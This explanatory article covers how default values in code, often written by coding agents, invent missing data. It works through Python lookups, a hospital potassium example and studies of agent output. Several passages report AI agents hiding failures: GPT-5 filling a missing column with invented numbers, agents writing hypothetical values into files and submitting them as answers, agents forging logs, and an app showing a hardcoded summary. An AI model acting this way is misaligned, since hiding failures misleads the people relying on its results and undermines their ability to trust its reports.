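# Default values in agent-written code: when they invent data and when they are safe

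## What a program does when a value is missing

A default value is a value that a program uses when the one it looked for is missing. For example, a web shop puts one item in the basket when the customer leaves the quantity blank, and a text editor uses a standard font until the user picks another. Defaults are common because real data has many gaps, and a program that stopped at every one would be of little use. Most defaults do no harm, but some stand in for facts. If a hospital program finds no potassium result for a patient and uses 4.0, a normal reading, it is working with an invented measurement.

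Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps with little supervision. Like human programmers, they can write a line that fills in a default when a value is missing. Whoever commissioned the code may read only part of it, and has little reason to stop at such a line because the program runs and its output looks complete.

### One record, three lookups

Python programs often hold a record as a dictionary, which is a table of keys and values. Here is a made-up one for a single patient:

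```python
record = {
    "patient_id": "P-0417",
    "sodium": 139,
    "glucose": None,     # ordered, no result yet
    "lab_note": "",      # the technician left the box blank
    "pain_score": 0,     # the patient reported no pain
}
```

The record has no entry for potassium. A programmer who wants one can ask for it in three common ways:

```python
record["potassium"]             # KeyError: 'potassium'
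record.get("potassium")         # None
record.get("potassium", 4.0)    # 4.0
```

The square brackets stop the program. According to the Python documentation's *Built-in Types*, `d[key]` raises a `KeyError` when the key is not in the dictionary. A `KeyError` is an exception, Python's signal that something has gone wrong, and unless other code catches it the program ends there, with a message that gives the missing key and the line that asked for it. Programmers call this failing fast: stopping with an error at the point where an assumption first proves false. (The guarantee holds for a plain dictionary. Python also lets a programmer build a variant with a method named `__missing__`, which supplies a value for any key that is not there, and on such a variant the brackets may raise nothing.)

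When a key is missing, `.get` with no second argument returns `None`, which the Python documentation says is used to "signify the absence of a value". The program continues, but often fails at the next step that needs a real value. For example, multiplying `None` by 1.5 raises a `TypeError`. Promptdojo's *parsing nested api responses*, an undated course page on reading AI-written code, warns against `response.get("choices")[0]` because the program still crashes if the key is missing, but with an error about `None` instead of the key.

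When the value is missing, the lookup with 4.0 as its second argument returns 4.0, and the program continues without an error. It can then multiply, average, print and save the 4.0 like any other number.

### Absent, null, empty and zero

"Missing" covers several states that a program can be written to tell apart. The potassium field is absent, meaning that its key is not there. The glucose field is null, meaning that its key is there but holds "no value", which Python writes as `None`. (JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange records, has its own `null`, which Python's JSON reader turns into `None`.) The laboratory note is empty because its key holds a value of zero length. The pain score is not missing, because the patient answered zero.

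An absent key, a null and an empty string can mean different things in the clinic. An absent key may mean that nobody ordered the test, or that the sending system has renamed the field. A null may mean that the sample is still in the laboratory. An empty string often comes from a form or a blank spreadsheet cell.

The table gives the result of each lookup for each state, where `k` is the key the program asks for. The last row, included for comparison, is a field in which somebody measured and recorded 4.0.

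| What the record holds for `k` | `k in record` | `record[k]` | `record.get(k)` | `record.get(k, 4.0)` | `record.get(k) or 4.0` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| absent (no such key) | `False` | `KeyError` | `None` | `4.0` | `4.0` |
| null (`None`) | `True` | `None` | `None` | `None` | `4.0` |
| empty (`""`) | `True` | `""` | `""` | `""` | `4.0` |
| a real zero (`0`) | `True` | `0` | `0` | `0` | `4.0` |
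| a recorded 4.0 | `True` | `4.0` | `4.0` | `4.0` | `4.0` |

Only square brackets distinguish all five states. Plain `.get` returns `None` for both an absent key and a null value. Hansen resolves this ambiguity in *Python KeyError Exceptions and How to Handle Them* with the `in` test, shown in the table's second column. The rightmost column shows 4.0 in every row, so that result doesn't distinguish any of the states.

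### Where `.get` and `or` go wrong

According to the Python documentation, `.get` returns the default only when the key is not in the dictionary. This patient's record has a `glucose` key whose value is `None`, so `record.get("glucose", 5.0)` returns `None`, though a programmer who writes that call probably expects a number in every case.

Nested records make it easy to run into a null that a default doesn't replace. Suppose a hospital system groups its results under a key named `labs`, and the code reads `record.get("labs", {}).get("potassium")`. If `labs` is absent, the first `.get` returns the empty dictionary `{}`, so the second `.get` still has something to search. But if the sending system transmits `labs` as null, the first `.get` returns `None`, which has no `.get` method, and the program crashes.

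The usual repair is to write `record.get("glucose") or 5.0`. This does deal with null, but it also replaces values that somebody recorded. Python evaluates `x or y` by the rule "if x is true, then x, else y", and for this purpose it counts a good many values as false. The Python documentation lists `None` and `False`, zero of any numeric type, and empty strings, lists and other collections. Programmers call these values falsy. The operator has no way of separating a falsy value that means "nothing here" from one that is a perfectly good answer:

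```python
record.get("pain_score") or 5    # 5, though the patient reported 0
```

A default supplied with `or` can erase the answer in a yes-or-no field. `record.get("consent") or True` returns `True` whether the patient agreed, refused or was never asked. A refusal is lost because the recorded `False` is falsy, so `or` replaces it with the default, as it would a missing value.

The same confusion can arise without `or`. Hansen's beginner tutorial looks up a person's age with `age = ages.get(person)`, then uses `if age:` to decide whether to print the age or a message that it is unknown. This works for the three adults in his dictionary, but a baby with a recorded age of 0 would be reported as unknown because 0 fails the test. Hansen also shows the variant `ages.get(person, 0)`, which returns 0 for anyone not in the dictionary, so a result of 0 could mean either a recorded age of 0 or a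 missing entry.

### The same operation in other forms

A reviewer who searches only for `.get(` will miss most of the ways a program can supply a default. The most common of the others are listed below.

- `getattr(patient, "potassium", 4.0)` reads a named attribute of an object instead of a key in a dictionary. According to the Python documentation, it returns the default if the attribute does not exist, and raises an `AttributeError` if the programmer gave no default.
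- `os.environ.get("PAGE_SIZE", "50")` reads an environment variable, a setting that the program receives from the system it runs on. The Python documentation's *os* gives the same rule for the equivalent `os.getenv`: the default applies only if the variable does not exist. A variable that somebody has set to nothing does exist, so the program gets `""`.
- `except KeyError: return 0` catches the exception from a failed lookup and puts a number in its place.
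- `df["potassium"].fillna(4.0)`, in the Python data library pandas, returns a copy of a whole column with every gap filled in.
- `COALESCE(potassium, 4.0)` is the version in SQL, the query language of most databases. It returns the first value in its list that is not null, and an empty string counts as a value, as an example in Vertica's *COALESCE* shows.
- `record.potassium || 4.0` and `record.potassium ?? 4.0` are the two versions in JavaScript, and they differ on zero.

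JavaScript has two operators that can supply a default. `||` behaves much like Python's `or` and replaces any falsy value. *Nullish coalescing*, from the team behind Google's V8 JavaScript engine, gives the example of a component with an `enabled` setting that should be on unless the user turns it off. With `||`, the setting comes out on even when the user sets it to false. The article calls this problem common, notes that it also affects empty strings and zeros, and gives it as the reason for the newer operator, `??`. MDN's *Nullish coalescing operator (??)* explains that `??` replaces only `null` and `undefined`, and JavaScript returns `undefined` for a property that doesn't exist. `??` therefore keeps a real zero or false, but it still turns a missing potassium result into 4.0.

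Three rules for when to use a default are common. Python's `.get` uses the default only when the key is absent, `??` when the value is absent or null, and `or` and `||` whenever the value is falsy. Code translated from one language to another can therefore handle a zero or a null differently, even though it looks equivalent.

The `except` form needs watching for a different reason, which is how much it can catch. An `except KeyError` block around a single lookup does the same as `.get` with a default. Real Python's *Dictionary Default Values*, a lesson on a tutorial site, puts the two side by side for a dictionary of how many apples people have. It labels the `except` block "Bad" and `apples.get("Jennifer", 0)` "Good", though both return 0 for Jennifer, who is not in the dictionary. The preference concerns style. A wider block is another matter:

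```python
try:
    potassium = float(record["potassium"])
except Exception:
    potassium = 0
```

This code sets potassium to 0 when the key is absent, when the value is null, or when a technician typed "4,1" with a comma and Python could not convert it to a number. An exception is "swallowed" when code catches it and neither handles nor reports it. A fallback is a value or a simpler code path that a program uses when the intended one fails. All these constructions are fallbacks, and a default is the smallest kind.

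In Python, `record.setdefault("potassium", 4.0)` returns 4.0 if the key is absent and also inserts that value into the record. Later code can therefore no longer check the original dictionary to see that potassium was missing, as it could after a `.get`, which leaves the dictionary unchanged.

### Fabricating and harmless defaults

`record.get("potassium", 4.0)` returns 4.0 both when somebody measured a potassium level of 4.0 and when nobody measured potassium at all. The lookup discards the difference between these two records, so a later step that receives only the 4.0 can't tell whether it was measured.

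A **fabricating default** is a default value that later code or readers mistake for a recorded fact. Programming tutorials on Programiz include two clear examples, both meant only to show the syntax. *Python Dictionary get()* looks up the salary of a person who has none recorded. Without a default, the result is `None`, which shows that the value is missing. With a default, it is `0.0`, which describes someone who earns nothing. The site's page on `getattr` calls `getattr(person, 'sex', 'Male')` and prints "The sex is: Male", although the program never stored the person's sex.

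The second half of the definition, about how later code and readers interpret the value, matters when the default is an impossible value. Some programmers write −1 for a missing potassium result. No real result is −1, so anyone who knows the convention can tell that the result is missing. The value becomes a fabrication at the first step that treats it as a real result, such as one that averages the column.

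A **harmless default** is one that is true whenever the value is absent, or that sets a choice the program's owner is free to make. Python's `Counter`, a dictionary for tallying things, has a default of the first kind. According to the Python documentation, looking up `'red'` in a new counter returns 0, through the `__missing__` method mentioned earlier. This loses no information, because an item absent from a tally has been counted zero times. The page size of 50 in the environment-variable example is a default of the second kind. It can't misstate a fact because it is only a preference, which somebody may later override.

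The same default can be correct in one program and invent data in another. In the apples example, if the dictionary lists everyone who has apples, `apples.get("Jennifer", 0)` correctly gives 0 if she is missing. If the dictionary holds answers to a survey that Jennifer has not returned, the same line invents an answer for her. This limits the usefulness of linters, which report suspect patterns in source code without running it, because the pattern is the same in both cases.

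Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge about the data, which programmers usually record in a schema. A schema lists a record's fields, their types, and which of them are required. If the schema marks potassium as required, a missing key means something went wrong in the data or in the program that sent it. If potassium is optional, its absence is legitimate, and the code has to be able to represent it. Without a schema or some other description of the data, the person or agent writing the lookup has to guess whether a missing value is an error.

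## How a default becomes a false result

A single default can shift an average, hide sick patients and give two people the same blood result. The example below uses invented figures. A hospital has 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have no potassium result. The 800 measured patients have a mean potassium of 4.2 mmol/L (millimoles per litre, the usual unit) and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their mean. Every morning a program prints a summary for the staff:

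```python
from statistics import mean, pstdev

values = [r.get("potassium", 4.0) for r in records]

print("patients:", len(values))
print("mean:", mean(values))
print("standard deviation:", pstdev(values))
print("normal:", sum(3.5 <= v <= 5.0 for v in values))
print("alarms:", sum(v < 2.5 or v > 6.5 for v in values))
```

The default enters when the program builds `values`, so 200 of the 1,000 numbers in that list are not measurements.

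### The effect on the mean and the spread

Let p be the share of patients without a result, d the default, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of the measured results. The reported mean is a weighted average of μ and d. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, equals the average of the squared values minus the square of their average. The squares of the measured results average σ² + μ², and the square of each default is d², so the reported variance is

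```
(1 − p)(σ² + μ²) + pd² − ((1 − p)μ + pd)²
```

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives the second of these two formulas:

```
reported mean     = (1 − p)μ + pd
reported variance = (1 − p)σ² + p(1 − p)(μ − d)²
```

The first term of the variance is the spread of the real results, scaled down because only some of the values are real. The second term is the spread added by the default values, which are all identical and differ from the real mean.

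Suppose 80% of the values in a dataset are present, with a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 0.25, and the code fills in the other 20% with a default. With a default of 0, the mean is 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.36 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 4.2² = 3.02. With a default of 4.0, the mean is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 4.16 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.2² = 0.206.

| Treatment of the 200 gaps | Mean | Standard deviation | What happens to the 200 patients |
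| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left out | 4.20 | 0.50 | the summary omits them |
| default of 0 | 3.36 | 1.74 | 200 absurd alarms |
| default of 4.0 | 4.16 | 0.45 | the summary counts them as normal |

No living patient has a potassium level of 0, so 200 such alarms in one morning would lead somebody to check the program. The default of 4.0 moves the mean by only 0.04 and raises no alarm. Suppose 10% of the unmeasured patients have a dangerous level. The default of 0 puts those 20 people on the alarm list, along with 180 false alarms, while the default of 4.0 reports them as normal, so nobody reading the summary has a reason to test them.

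The plausible default also makes the data look less spread out than they are. In this example, any default within about 0.56 of the measured mean gives a smaller standard deviation than the real results have. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) warns that mean imputation, which fills each gap with the average of the known values, likewise tends to understate the variance, and that filling with zeros often biases the results. An analyst who takes all 1,000 values for measurements will also overstate the precision of the mean, reporting a 95% margin of error of about 0.028 when the margin for the 800 real results is 0.035.

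### Finding a plausible default afterwards

Data quality researchers call such a value a disguised missing value. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines it as one that looks valid and falls within the permitted range, although the real value is missing. According to the catalog, a placeholder satisfies a NOT NULL constraint, the database rule that a column may never hold a null. The constraint, which is meant to guarantee complete data, can therefore push programmers to invent values.

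Disguised missing values are common in published data. In *FAHES*, Qahtan, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2018) manually checked 100 tables chosen at random from sources that included the American and British governments' open-data sites. More than half contained disguised missing values. Some, such as −1 for a reference number, were easy to suspect, but others, such as 1 January 2001 for the date of a medical event, could pass every check on the table.

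In the Pima Indians Diabetes data, a well-known medical data set covering 768 women, some missing measurements were recorded as 0, even where a zero is absurd. The data set was described in the original repository's index as having no missing values, according to mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the documentation of a copy for the statistics language R. *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) reports a blood pressure of 0 in 35 records, a skin-fold thickness of 0 in 227, an insulin level of 0 in 374 and a body mass index of 0 in 11. Most earlier machine-learning studies had presumed the data complete. The same table has 111 women with 0 pregnancies, which is an ordinary value, so deleting every zero would destroy real data. The corrected version marks the zeros as missing in five columns and leaves the pregnancy counts unchanged.

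Anyone who knows what blood pressure is can tell that those zeros aren't real readings. Hua and Pei also suspected that the age of 21, which appears in 63 records, was a default. But 21 was also the youngest age in the data, and many of those women may really have been 21.

Hua and Pei then tested how well a program could find plausible fake values. Their method looks for a value whose records resemble a random sample of the whole table, as they would if a default had been scattered at random. They took a table of 699 breast cancer cases and overwrote one column in 8% of them with a 6, a legal value on that column's scale of 1 to 10. The column then held 56 false sixes and 26 real ones. The method marked 55 of the false sixes as suspect, but also 20 of the real ones. This is a good result for a program with no medical knowledge, but it depended on the fakes being frequent and random.

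The hospital would have the same trouble telling defaults from real results. If its laboratory reports potassium to one decimal place and the results follow a bell curve, about 60 of the measured patients have a genuine 4.0. A doctor who suspects the value would have to retest about 260 people to cover the 200 who were given the default.

### When a supplier renames the field

Suppose next that the company behind the laboratory software renames `potassium` to `potassium_mmol_l`, and nobody changes the summary program. Every lookup now fails to find the field, so the share p is 1, the reported mean equals the default, and the variance is zero. The summary shows 1,000 patients with a mean of 4.0, all normal, and no alarms. Patients whose measured potassium is dangerously high also appear as 4.0.

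No real group of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of zero, but somebody has to read that line to notice the problem. A manager who looks only at the number of alarms would think the morning had gone unusually well. If the program had kept the gaps as `None` and counted them, the count would have jumped overnight from 200 to 1,000, which simple monitoring can catch.

A gradual change is harder to see because neither the mean nor the standard deviation looks wrong by itself. If the supplier updates half of the laboratories first, and 400 of the 800 real results disappear, the mean falls from 4.16 to 4.08 and the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.33.

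AI agents run into a similar mismatch when they query outside services. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined what happens when an agent's search returns zero rows. In one group of cases, the agents tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term for the category was "it", so every search came back empty. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on an empty response. The agent tried another value in only 11 of those 94 runs, and none of the 11 recovered any data. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows.

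Most of the agents' answers in the study hedged instead of reporting an empty search as a definite negative finding. An agent that receives an empty response can see that the result is missing. If the code between the service and the agent had replaced the missing result with 4.0, the agent would have had no such cue.

### Why the missing patients may be the ones who matter

The formulas describe what the program reports, but the error in its mean depends on the real potassium levels of the 200 unmeasured patients. If their true mean is m, the reported mean is wrong by p(d − m). If they are sicker than the rest and m is 5.0, the true mean for all 1,000 patients is 4.36, so the reported 4.16 is too low by 0.20. Leaving the 200 out gives 4.20, which is still too low by 0.16. Removing the default therefore doesn't correct the average, but it does keep the 200 missing values visible.

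Statisticians have long asked when an analyst may ignore the reason for a gap. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions, and they depend on how the chance of a value being missing relates to the data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of an online book on missing data, explains the three categories that grew out of this work. They apply to the potassium example as follows:

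- *Missing completely at random*: every patient has the same chance of having no result. A porter drops a rack of sample tubes, for example.
- *Missing at random*: the chance is the same within groups that the recorded data identify. One ward has an unreliable analyser, and the records show which patients were on that ward.
- *Missing not at random*: the chance varies for reasons that the recorded data do not capture, possibly including the missing value itself. Patients with very high potassium collapse and go to intensive care before anyone takes the sample.

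The name "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because data can fit this middle category while one ward has far more gaps than another. Rubin's paper defines the conditions, but the judgement that real data seldom meet them comes from later practice. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls the completely random case "often unrealistic" and notes that most simple fixes depend on it. A fixed default of 4.0 is even less likely to work, because it gives the right mean only if the unmeasured patients happen to average 4.0.

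Hospital records support this, though the direction varies. *A prospective study of consecutive emergency medical admissions* followed 409 patients on the elderly care wards of a hospital in York, of whom 109 lacked at least one blood test. Gaps were about equally common among survivors (28%) and patients who died (25%). The researchers filled each gap with the median for people of the same age and sex. These values looked more reasonable for survivors than for the patients who died, who had higher potassium, among other differences.

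Intensive care patients without a test result may be healthier than those with one. *Prognostic Value of the Total Bilirubin‐to‐Albumin Ratio in Critically Ill Patients* compared patients with and without two liver-related blood results from within a day of admission. Those with results were more severely ill and more likely to die, presumably because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that knowing a value was missing could help predict death.

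In one case, a normal default even worked better than more elaborate methods. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested an AI model that warns hospital staff when a patient may deteriorate. The model fills in missing laboratory results with normal values. Its predictions got worse when the researchers instead used averages or statistical estimates based on the patient's other data. Their explanation is that a doctor who orders no test has often judged the patient to be well, and a normal value preserves some of that judgement. In another comparison, a model that used only vital signs and age did better when the researchers added a yes-or-no field for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests.

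This is a fair argument for replacing missing values with normal ones in a prediction model that somebody has tested against real outcomes, but a poor one for doing so in the morning summary, which presents each 4.0 as a patient's result. It also fails if values start going missing for a different reason, such as a supplier renaming a field.

### Two people with the same empty ID

A default can also corrupt the links between records. A join combines two tables by pairing the rows that have equal values in a chosen column, such as a patient's ID. In the following invented data, Ben and Carla have no ID on file, and neither do their blood results:

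```python
patients = [
    {"name": "Ana", "id": "4471"},
    {"name": "Ben"},
    {"name": "Carla"},
]
results = [
    {"id": "4471", "potassium": 4.1},
    {"potassium": 6.8},     # Ben's sample
    {"potassium": 4.0},     # Carla's sample
]

by_id = {}
for r in results:
    by_id[r.get("id", "")] = r["potassium"]

for p in patients:
    print(p["name"], by_id[p.get("id", "")])
```

The program prints 4.1 for Ana and 4.0 for both Ben and Carla. It stores both of the results without an ID under the key `""`, so Carla's overwrites Ben's dangerous 6.8, and the lookup then returns Carla's result for both of them. Using an empty string as an ID makes the program treat two people as the same person, even though the string looks like a cautious default because it contains no information.

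A database join on the same default instead pairs every patient who has an empty ID with every result that has one, so Ben and Carla produce four rows, two of them false. With 200 such patients and 200 such results, the join produces 40,000 rows. SQL avoids this if the ID stays null, because it doesn't treat one null as equal to another. The pandas `merge` function does match null keys with each other, so the programmer has to set those rows aside before merging.

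Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, describe a similar multiplication in the work of an AI agent. Asked to place two top-five rankings side by side, the agent joined them without specifying which rows belonged together and got a well-formed table of 25 rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), which describes a system of agents that write data-processing code, notes that such a table has a valid structure and plausible column names. A model reviewing its own output is unlikely to notice the error, but counting the rows exposes it.

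Leaving the key null can also lose data, because an ordinary inner join drops every row that has no partner. Ben and Carla would be missing from the result. Yan and colleagues show an agent that lost a whole year of data in a join that ran without error.

Those two joins come from an audit by Yan and colleagues of 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent, had scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of those runs (70% of them, and 38% of all 1,054 tasks), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. The 405 runs measure silent errors in general, not defaults specifically, because fabricated or unsupported data was only one of five error categories and the most common was choosing the wrong data or the wrong part of it.

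### What filling with zero did to a failure detector

*DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a zero default with two alternatives. DAAF is a system that examines what an AI agent did, estimates whether the agent failed at its task, and picks a part of the agent to change. It estimates failure from oddities in the agent's actions, feedback from the user, and disagreement between repeated attempts at the task. Some of these signals are often unavailable, for example because the user said nothing or the agent ran only once.

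Each signal runs from 0 to 1, and a higher number means stronger evidence of failure. For user feedback, 0 means the user explicitly reported success, so a program that fills in 0 when the user was silent records a success report that the user never gave.

Yuan and colleagues compared this zero filling with mean imputation and with explicit marking, in which the detector also receives a flag for whether each signal was available. They measured the results by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

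| Treatment of unavailable signals | AUROC, 114 test tasks | AUROC, 50 development tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| explicit marking | 56.06% | 73.92% |
| mean imputation | 56.06% | 73.92% |
| filling with zero | 44.58% | 48.00% |

On the development tasks, filling with zero made a moderately useful detector slightly worse than chance. The drop was smaller on the test tasks, but the detector was already weak there.

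The first two rows have identical scores, so the experiment does not support explicit marking over mean imputation, as Yuan and colleagues say. A likely reason is that the detector adds up a contribution from each signal. For a missing signal, explicit marking adds a fixed, learned amount, and mean imputation adds the amount that an average signal would. If those amounts are similar, the two methods will rank the runs in much the same order. Filling with zero instead adds the same amount as a real report of success.

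The numbers are also uncertain. The test set had 83 failures and 31 successes, and the development set had 25 of each. For sets this small, the 95% margin of error of a single AUROC is roughly 12 to 16 percentage points by a standard approximation, and Yuan and colleagues report no margins for this comparison. They also chose the model's settings using the development tasks, where the drop was largest.

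AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks runs overall. Mean imputation did not worsen that ranking, but in the hospital's summary it would assign a potassium of 4.2 to each of the 200 patients who had no measurement, and the program would count them all as normal.

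## Why coding agents write such defaults, and how often

Nobody seems to have counted how often coding agents write defaults that invent data. The closest evidence is a comparison of agents' code with human code, a small experiment with a missing column, and reports from people who use the agents. These suggest that agents hide errors more often than human programmers do, but they don't show that agents write more defaults. The explanations for agents' habits are still hypotheses.

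### Agents' code compared with human code

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) compared 955 files from coding agents with 955 from human programmers. He used his own scanner, also named AIRA, which applies fixed rules to find code patterns that can hide a failure. It covers Python, JavaScript and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript with declared types) and rates each finding as high, medium or low severity.

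The agents' files came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by coding agents. For the human-written files, Parris gathered 1,636 candidates from pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, leaving out any with signs of AI use. He then chose files that matched the agents' files in language and size, with at most four from any one project.

| Measure | Agents' files | Human files | Ratio |
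| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high-severity findings per file | 0.435 | 0.242 | 1.80 |
| the same, JavaScript only | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| the same, Python only | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| the same, TypeScript only | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |
| swallowed or broadly caught exceptions | 263 | 185 | 1.42 |
| fallbacks | 33 | 35 | 0.94 |
| ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 | 0.94 |

An ambiguous return value, such as `None`, could mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search failed. The rows for ambiguous return values and fallbacks are the most relevant to defaults, and neither shows an excess in the agents' code.

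The headline ratio of 1.80 counts only high-severity findings, so it probably leaves out fallbacks and ambiguous return values. In an earlier audit of six company systems, the scanner rated every fallback as low severity and every ambiguous return value as medium, though it may have rated them differently here. With all severities included, the agents' files had 1,196 findings and the human files 914, a ratio of 1.31.

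The fallback counts are too small to establish that agents and humans write fallbacks at the same rate. If the findings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.94 would run from about 0.6 to 1.5, so agents could be writing 50% more fallbacks than humans. The same calculation for exceptions gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.7, which excludes equal rates.

A count of fallbacks, however large, doesn't show how many of them invent data, because a true default and a false one can look the same in source code. Agents and humans could write equal numbers of fallbacks and differ in how many are false. The excess of swallowed exceptions doesn't show this either, because many `except` blocks only write to a log and continue, without substituting a value.

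Parris is the study's only author, and he built the scanner to look for a pattern he already suspected. The scanner's severity ratings are rules of thumb. The study is also observational, and he matched files on language and size but not on what the software does. If agents more often work on code that calls outside services, which fail often and lead any programmer to catch many exceptions, the type of work would explain some of the gap.

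The agents' files also came from fewer projects than the human files. They came from 135 projects, an average of seven files each, while the human files came from 279, an average of between three and four. A few projects with unusual code could therefore have a large effect on the agents' figure. In Parris's pilot study, which had 300 files in each group, a single file had a similar effect on the human figure for TypeScript. It supplied 22 of the group's 32 high-severity findings and made humans look worse than agents in that language. Python was about level in the pilot, at 0.11 for agents and 0.12 for humans, but had the largest ratio in the later study.

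### A test with a missing column

Jamie Twiss ran a smaller test that comes closer to the question. He described it in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a guest article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. Twiss gave a broken Python program to nine versions of ChatGPT and asked each of them to fix it, with ten trials per version. The program used a column named `index_value` in a pandas data frame, which is a table of rows and named columns, but the table had no such column. In outline, the failing line and GPT-5's repair were:

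```python
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1   # KeyError: 'index_value'
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1            # runs, with invented content
```

GPT-5 filled the new column with the row index plus one in all ten trials. Pandas numbers rows from 0 by default, so the column holds 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever the missing data would have been. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 mostly revealed that the original column was missing. No code can recover data that isn't there, so the useful response was to report the problem.

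GPT-5's repair goes further than a default, which applies only when the real value is missing. The repaired program would ignore a proper `index_value` column even if somebody later supplied a table that had one.

Twiss's prompt asked for code without commentary, which removed the easiest way to report a missing column. A forum commenter, lad, replied to TheFogan that asking for a fix without an explanation invites a bad solution. The commenter could also imagine a programmer writing `index_value` when they meant the index. If so, GPT-5 corrected a slip, and its answer may have been what the user wanted. The commenter still thought Twiss was right that the output had got worse.

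Separate evidence suggests that the options a prompt allows have a large effect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied agents warned that data from an outside service looked suspect. The agents usually gave a number anyway, and 70.1% of answers after a warning were wrong. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut that to 18.2%. The experiment tested agents' answers, not the code they write, but it supports the objection to Twiss's prompt.

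A prompt can also ask for invented data. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three models write 450 Python scripts for safety calculations on building sites. Some of the requests deliberately left out necessary figures, as a hurried worker might. About 45% of the scripts that ran gave wrong results without an error, and less formal requests led the models to invent missing values more often. But every model had standing instructions to "hardcode realistic test variables for any missing information", and the models were small and are now dated. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent invents values without being asked.

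Twiss's result is good evidence that GPT-5 could behave this way, but his sample is small too. GPT-5 did so in all ten trials, which is consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%. All ten used the same broken program, so they cannot show how GPT-5 handled other missing data. The models he tested are no longer current, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models released in 2026, so his result is weak evidence about the agents people use now.

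*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a similar failure during ordinary data analysis, where nobody had set an impossible task. A model guessed that a column was named `age` when its real name was `AGE_YRS`. It had also protected its code against missing columns, either by checking that the column existed or with a `try`/`except` block. Such code might look like this:

```python
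if "age" in df.columns:
    average_age = df["age"].mean()
else:
    average_age = 0.0
```

The program ran without an exception, and similar code reported averages of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers even though the data were all there. The default hid the model's wrong guess at a column name. A `KeyError` would have given the model a reason to print the column names and try again, which a coding agent can do in seconds.

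In the same study, a model failed to get its Python code working, wrote hypothetical values to a file and submitted them as its answer. The study is qualitative, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

### What users report

Programmers who use coding agents report that the agents also write fallbacks for larger pieces of code than a single lookup. Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, says he sees this constantly in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. He had asked Codex to group a wiki's pages by topic. The Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network, suits this task. In his experience, an agent usually adds a simpler fallback in case that method fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. Both methods produce groups of pages, so a user who isn't careful may not know which one ran.

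Goedecke's other examples include a spam detector that falls back to a basic keyword check, and code that fills part of a data set with placeholders when an outside service doesn't supply the data. He considers the habit most harmful in prototypes. A programmer testing an idea usually runs the code and measures the result without reading every line. If the fallback ran, the programmer has measured the fallback instead of the idea, and may drop a good idea or keep a bad one.

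In January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reported on more than 15 applications it had built with five coding tools. One was a journal with a button that generates a short summary of the day's entry. The agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key for an outside AI service, so the call to that service failed. The app then displayed a summary that the agent had written into the code, beginning "Today was a good day…". It would have shown the same summary regardless of what the user had written.

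This is a fabricating default because the user takes the sentence for a summary of what they wrote. In another failure of the summary button, the code caught the error and logged it in the developer console, where ordinary users don't look. The screen stayed on "Generating…", which at least gave the user a sign that something was wrong.

DAPLab sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns and concluded that agents prioritize runnable code over correct code. Its post shows which tools produced each pattern but not how often, and it doesn't compare the results with human-built applications.

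User complaints give a wider view but no better estimate of frequency. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started from 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 as real safety failures. In 53 of these, about one in ten, the agent had forged evidence such as terminal logs or data fields. Few of these cases may involve a default in code. The share also doesn't measure how often agents fail, and the complaints probably miss many invented values because users can report only what they notice.

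### Possible causes

Parris proposes that training teaches models to hide failures, and calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Raters see a crash at once, but they may not notice a wrong number in a finished table. If they penalize the crash more heavily, the model learns to avoid crashes even where a crash would be the right result. Goedecke similarly guesses that code with fallbacks succeeds more often during training.

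Automatic tests can have the same effect as human raters, depending on what they check. Suppose a model can write either a strict lookup, which stops when a field is missing, or one with a default. Let a be the share of training tasks in which a field is missing and the tests accept the default's output, and let b be the share in which a field is missing and the tests demand an error. On all other tasks the two versions score the same. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, then

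```
average advantage of the default = a − b
```

Training favours defaults only if a is larger than b. If no test includes a missing field, both are zero, so this pressure disappears.

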